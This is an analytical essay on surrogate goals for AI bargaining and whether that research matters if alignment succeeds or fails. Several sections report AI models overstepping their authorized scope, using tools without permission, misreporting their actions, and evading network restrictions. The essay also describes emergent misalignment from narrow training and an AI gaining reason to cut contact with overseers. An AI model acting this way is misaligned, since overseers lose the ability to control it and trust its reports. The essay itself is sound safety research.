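One practical advantage of this method is that a rival can read the software that calls the model, although it still has to trust the model to detect and rewrite threats correctly. The method should also keep working when the model changes. If an update lowers the concession rate for original threats from 80% to 60%, the rate for surrogate threats should fall with it, because the same model answers both. A fine-tuned model might need new training after such an update. Missed threats may not be a great problem, since a threatener who wants to use the surrogate has a strong reason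 to make its threat unmistakable.

The translation is harder to get right. In the experiments, each scenario described a harmful threat that the threatener could realistically have made, so the rewriting step only had to substitute something similar. In practice, someone with no means of harming David could also threaten to burn $10,000. The instructions tell the model to replace this with a more usual threat at the same cost, so the software might respond as if the threatener could harm David. David would then be paying people who could not otherwise have threatened him, and the method would no longer be threatener-neutral. A better translator would have to estimate what each threatener could have done instead, including nothing at all. That requires judging the abilities of strangers who have a reason to exaggerate them.

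A policy for answering threats also doesn't affect how the AI plans. An AI that relies on the three-step method doesn't care whether anyone carries out a surrogate threat, so it has no reason to consider the risk of one when it sets its demands. It may then demand more, as Kovarik warned, even if its developers installed the method before it made any demands.

Matching responses may therefore be enough for an assistant that advises on individual threats while people decide what to demand, provided they don't raise their demands because of it. An AI that does its own bargaining over a long period probably needs an aversion strong enough to shape its plans as well as its replies. The 2026 experiments tested single decisions, so they provide no evidence that anyone can build such an aversion into a language model.

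## Control over AI values: whether the work matters if alignment succeeds or fails

One objection to researching surrogate goals today is that the work would make little difference, whether alignment succeeds or fails. If developers learn to set an AI's values precisely, they can build an AI that wants what they want and bargains better than they do, and it can adopt a surrogate goal whenever that would help. If developers never learn to do this, they won't be able to install a surrogate goal, just as they won't be able to install honesty.

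No critic seems to have published this dilemma as an objection to surrogate goals in particular. The closest argument comes from Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), who work on AI conflict themselves. Their series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, compares such work with work on intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their overseers want. The series focuses on wars that the overseers would not endorse on reflection. It says that work specific to conflict would be "redundant" if intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary for preventing those wars.

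The objection therefore holds only if alignment is enough where it succeeds and nothing else helps where it fails. Clifton and colleagues doubt both claims. They expect serious disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely various conflicts are and how much alignment an intervention requires, because hardly anyone would deny that conflict work could help in some possible case.

### An aligned AI can still bargain badly

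An AI that wants what its overseers want could still start a war they would regret. According to Clifton and colleagues, this requires two failures. First, the AI lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands its overseers' preferences, for example by underestimating how bad they would find a war. Second, consulting the overseers fails to prevent the mistake.

An aligned AI has good reason to consult its overseers before it does anything irreversible, which should catch many errors. But Clifton and colleagues list situations in which asking would not help. Developers may already have settled on a type of AI that cannot solve commitment problems, the AI may have unintentionally distorted its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe may have left the overseers unable to intervene.

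An AI aligned with its overseer's wishes may fail to adopt a useful surrogate goal because the overseer doesn't understand the idea. If the AI asks permission to start treating burned banknotes as a disaster, it will sound broken to a manager who has never heard of surrogate goals. The manager will refuse, and an obedient AI will accept the refusal. To prevent this, the AI must be able to explain the idea, and the overseer must have time to listen.

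A capable AI could probably explain the idea, though, and could raise it long before any dispute. Clifton and colleagues grant that aligned assistants might do much of the research on conflict far faster than people can. They conclude that researchers should put off questions that can wait and think about how to use such assistants well. One product they have in mind is a manual for overseers on training AI systems to avoid failures of cooperation. They also acknowledge that alignment research may be the better way to reduce conflict.

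If alignment succeeds, the remaining job is fairly small. Somebody has to make sure that the first aligned systems and their overseers know about SPIs and have not ruled them out. That could still be worth a few people's time, but it hardly requires a large research field.

### The ban on changing values

DiGiovanni's example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval applies if alignment succeeds, because only an obedient AI would keep to the ban after a war had killed everyone who could enforce it. He proposes an exception that would let the AI adopt surrogate goals when it can't reach any human. He thinks this would preserve the option of an SPI with minimal risk of misalignment.

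That seems optimistic if the AI itself judges whether the conditions hold. A surrogate goal is defined by its purpose, and an AI with faulty values could describe many changes to its goals as ways to deflect threats. If the AI may change its goals only when it can't reach any human, an AI that wants to change them has a reason to lose contact with its overseers, or to make little effort to restore it. A rival could also jam the connection and then make threats chosen to steer the change.

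Recent models have interpreted their limits loosely. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, if a model treats the absence of a prohibition as permission, its developers should be cautious about giving it written exceptions to its limits.

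The exception might also come too late. An AI arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments, and one that has just fought a war of extinction has probably already made many. A surrogate goal could still protect it against rivals it hasn't yet met.

Whether the exception is worth having depends on how bad one thinks each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would prevent a terrible conflict in one future out of 100,000 and cause a loss of control in one out of 10,000. It would then be worth having only if the conflict were more than ten times as bad as the loss of control. Someone worried about astronomical suffering may well believe that. An AI company probably won't, especially since the exception is useful only in futures where its staff and customers can't be reached and are quite possibly dead. CLR would be asking companies to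 accept a risk they care about in return for a benefit that few of them have considered.

It would be safer for developers to approve a particular surrogate goal in advance and specify when the AI may adopt it. The AI would then not need to invent a goal, and reviewers could test its behaviour with the approved one before deployment. Developers could instead keep the ban on changing values and permit a policy for responding to surrogate threats, which the ban need not forbid. Such a policy protects less than a real surrogate goal, but humans can inspect and reverse it, which should matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to allow it.

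### How well developers control what they train

According to the dilemma, developers could not install a surrogate goal at all if alignment fails. Experiments on language models support the weaker conclusion that developers can change a model's behaviour quite easily but have trouble changing only what they meant to change.

The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful or incorrect data about a narrow subject makes it misbehave far outside that subject. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three contributions to this research. It co-wrote the original paper, and it helped show that training on examples of reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, can have the same effect. The third is a case study that found emergent misalignment even though the training data displayed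 no misaligned behaviour.

That last finding is the most relevant to surrogate goals, because their training data would also look harmless. Examples of a model paying up when someone threatens to burn banknotes might teach it to give in to strange demands generally, or to care less about its user's money. The April 2026 experiments found no sign of a general tendency to give in to strange demands, though fine-tuning did change some behaviour when nobody was making a threat.

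CLR also led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and afterwards they use the model without that instruction. For example, if the training data contains insecure computer code, the instruction asks for insecure code. The model can then learn to write such code because it was asked to, so training is less likely to make its general character worse.

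*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) explains why inoculation prompting can be an incomplete remedy. A model can fit its training data by shifting its overall tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to particular contexts, such as a code template or a role-play instruction. Inoculation prompting reduces the overall shift but may leave the context-specific tendencies in place. The model then misbehaves broadly again when it sees a cue resembling the training data. The same can happen when developers mix harmless examples into the data or train the model on harmless examples afterwards.

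Anthropic nevertheless reported that the remedy reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, and said it had started using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues treat the gap between that result and their own as a puzzle.

The cues can be hard to anticipate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine the bad behaviour to contexts containing an invented marker word. Even without the marker, telling the resulting model that it was an assistant in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode made it misbehave more. Even negating the inoculation instruction often brought the behaviour out, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

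*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help in finding such cues. A prompt tends to restore more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicts the effect better than comparisons of wording alone, so developers might use it to search for triggers they would not have thought of.

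A surrogate goal could fail in the same way, by working only in situations that resemble its training. If the target concedes to surrogate threats as often as intended in tests but much less often in a real dispute, a threatener who knows this will go back to the original threat. The target is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal, unless its owners trusted the tests and raised their demands.

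### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI encountered these difficulties with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026 but decided in September not to release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions.

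The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying base model. It will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

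This is fairly strong evidence that a well-funded developer cannot yet reliably produce even the traits it most wants. It is much weaker evidence about surrogate goals, because the reported problems concerned obedience and honesty, and nobody was trying to instill a new goal. OpenAI also found these problems before release, but it would have more trouble noticing that it had failed to instill a surrogate goal, since such a goal has no visible effect until someone makes a threat.

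The case also suggests two practical obstacles. A rival has little reason to believe what an AI says about its goals if that AI misreports its own actions. A company struggling to balance persistence against obedience will also be reluctant to add another disposition with no obvious commercial use.

A separate incident that month shows how quickly lock-out could happen in a poorly controlled system. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different OpenAI model, in training on 20 September, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Nothing suggests that this model made commitments to anyone, but a future system that could bind a successor might need only a few seconds to do so.

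### Whether a surrogate goal would last

Developers usually train a model more than once, so a surrogate goal also has to survive later training. Baumann's requirement that the goal not affect an agent's other activities may help. Training a model to write code or answer medical questions gives it few occasions to act on an aversion to burned money, and so few chances to unlearn it.

The results on conditional misalignment are encouraging because they show that dispositions that appear only in particular contexts can survive later training on harmless data, and a surrogate goal is one such disposition. But concession equivalence requires more than survival. If later training changes how often the model gives in to original threats, the rate for surrogate threats has to change with it.

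Training in negotiation is more dangerous. Suppose a developer rewards an agent according to how well its owner does, and some of the practice opponents make threats and carry them out. In the earlier worked example, the owner loses 20 if the agent concedes. If the agent refuses, the owner loses 100 when the threat was against the original goal and nothing when it was against the surrogate. The agent will therefore learn to concede to threats against the original goal and refuse threats against the surrogate, which gives threateners a reason to target the original goal again.

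The developer could prevent this by scoring an executed surrogate threat as a loss of 100. This is easy, but every team that later trains the model has to know about it, so a short note in the company's training guidelines might help more than proving another theorem.

Advanced AI systems may design their own successors, which may not keep the surrogate goal. An AI that cares about both its original goals and the surrogate has reason to build a successor that does too. It might add a new surrogate to protect the old one, which would do no harm by the original standards as long as rivals could follow the change. An AI that only follows a policy about surrogate threats doesn't care about the surrogate itself, so it would pass the policy on only if it understood the policy's purpose or was instructed to.

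Finnveden's list of projects for Forethought includes experiments on this question, testing whether language models can keep a surrogate goal while modifying themselves or designing future systems. The April 2026 experiments leave the question open. Finnveden also doubts that fine-tuning carries over to strange situations in which humans have lost control, because developers can't easily recreate them in training. He thinks fine-tuning is somewhat more likely than larger changes to produce a shallow fix that covers only the cases developers can test. This is a serious concern for surrogate goals because the conflicts that most need them are unlike any that developers could test.

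### What can still help if alignment fails

One reply to the dilemma is that partial control may be enough. Finnveden argues that some traits could be easy to influence even if full alignment proved too hard. A lack of spite, for example, might be common under certain kinds of training, so developers could obtain it without a very precise search, which would never work for something as complex as human values. A surrogate goal such as an aversion to burned banknotes is much simpler than human values, but it is unlikely to arise unless someone aims for it.

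Clifton and colleagues make a similar argument with an example in which overseers train several AI systems together and keep whichever earns the highest reward. Each system gains by lowering the others' rewards, so it may come to want to thwart the others' goals. The overseers can remove this pressure by not rewarding the systems competitively, even if they have no idea what goals the systems are forming. They have to make this change before a system understands that it is in training and behaves well only for that reason.

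They expect coarse changes like this to work better on misaligned AI than fine adjustments to how it bargains. That is a reason to favour CLR's work on personas over its work on surrogate goals, at least if alignment fails.

Partial success is also worth more in reducing spite than in installing a surrogate goal. An AI that is half as spiteful will probably accept some deals it would otherwise have refused. A half-installed surrogate goal may achieve nothing, because threateners in the worked example ignore the surrogate if the target concedes to threats against it less than 70% of the time. So this reply is much weaker for surrogate goals than for the general idea that work on conflict can still help if alignment fails.

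Developers who can't shape an AI's values might still control the software around it. That software could rewrite a surrogate threat as an ordinary one before the model sees it, as one method in the 2026 experiments did. This doesn't require giving the AI a new value, but it protects only an AI that acts through the software. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, and a system that did this in a negotiation could bypass the rewriting.

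A better reply is that misaligned AI systems would also gain from SPIs. A war destroys resources they want, so they could choose a simulated war instead, even if nobody designed them to. People would only need to ensure that these systems know about the option before making commitments that exclude it. DiGiovanni mentions that companies could take the very simple measure of putting high-quality material about SPIs in training data. It is probably easier to give an AI knowledge than values, and an AI can use that knowledge whatever its goals are.

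If every powerful AI were indifferent to suffering, their SPIs would spare the victims of war only by accident. The research matters most to people worried about s-risks if at least one side acts for someone who cares about suffering. Suppose a company keeps control of its AI, while a rival's AI escapes control and threatens to create vast suffering because the company's side hates that outcome most. The company's AI can adopt a surrogate goal. This works even if the rival's AI lacks good values, because threatening the surrogate instead is in that AI's own interest once it can verify the goal.

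Some developers may succeed in controlling their AIs' values while others fail. The dilemma leaves out this possibility because it treats control as something the whole world either has or lacks. The successful developers would be best placed to install a surrogate goal, and they would have powerful opponents to protect themselves from.

Keeping the option of an SPI open requires the least control over an AI's values. A company can leave out a harmful restriction even if it doesn't know how to give its AI any particular value. But an AI that is out of control might not have obeyed the restriction anyway, so advice about such restrictions helps mainly if alignment succeeds. If alignment fails, the main danger is that AI systems make hasty commitments, which companies can influence only through what the systems learn before they escape.

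### Why the estimates depend on each other

The dilemma also affects how to estimate the value of the work. The earlier product formula included the chance that the design works and the share of cases in which AI systems would not have used it without this work. Both depend on how much control developers have, and they tend to move in opposite directions as that control changes. The following figures are invented.

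| | High control | Low control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this level of control | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Chance that the design works | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2875 |
| Share of cases in which AI systems would not use it anyway | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2375 |
| Product of the last two | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The correct average is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.015, or about 0.024. Averaging the two factors separately and then multiplying gives 0.2875 × 0.2375, or about 0.068, nearly three times too high. The error arises because the design works best where AI systems would mostly have adopted it without help. With the earlier example's 5% chance of conflict and work that closes 2% of the gap, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in about one case in 42,000 instead of one in 15,000.

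These figures favour the dilemma, however, because they leave out anything between good control and almost none. Suppose there is a 25% chance of partial control, taken from the low-control share. Suppose also that, under partial control, the design works half the time and AI systems would fail to use it unaided in 25% of cases. The average then rises to about 0.051, and partial control accounts for three-fifths of it. If the chance of partial control is only 5%, the average is about 0.029.

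The value of the work depends heavily on whether there will be a period when developers can fairly reliably give AI systems a bargaining disposition that the systems would not have chosen themselves. Language models have already been in roughly this state. Fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 to respond roughly as a surrogate goal requires, and the model probably would not have thought of the idea unprompted. But GPT-3.5 could not have waged a war or bound a successor. The period matters only if it lasts until AI systems can do such things, and it may end sooner if their judgment about bargaining improves as fast as their ability to make commitments.
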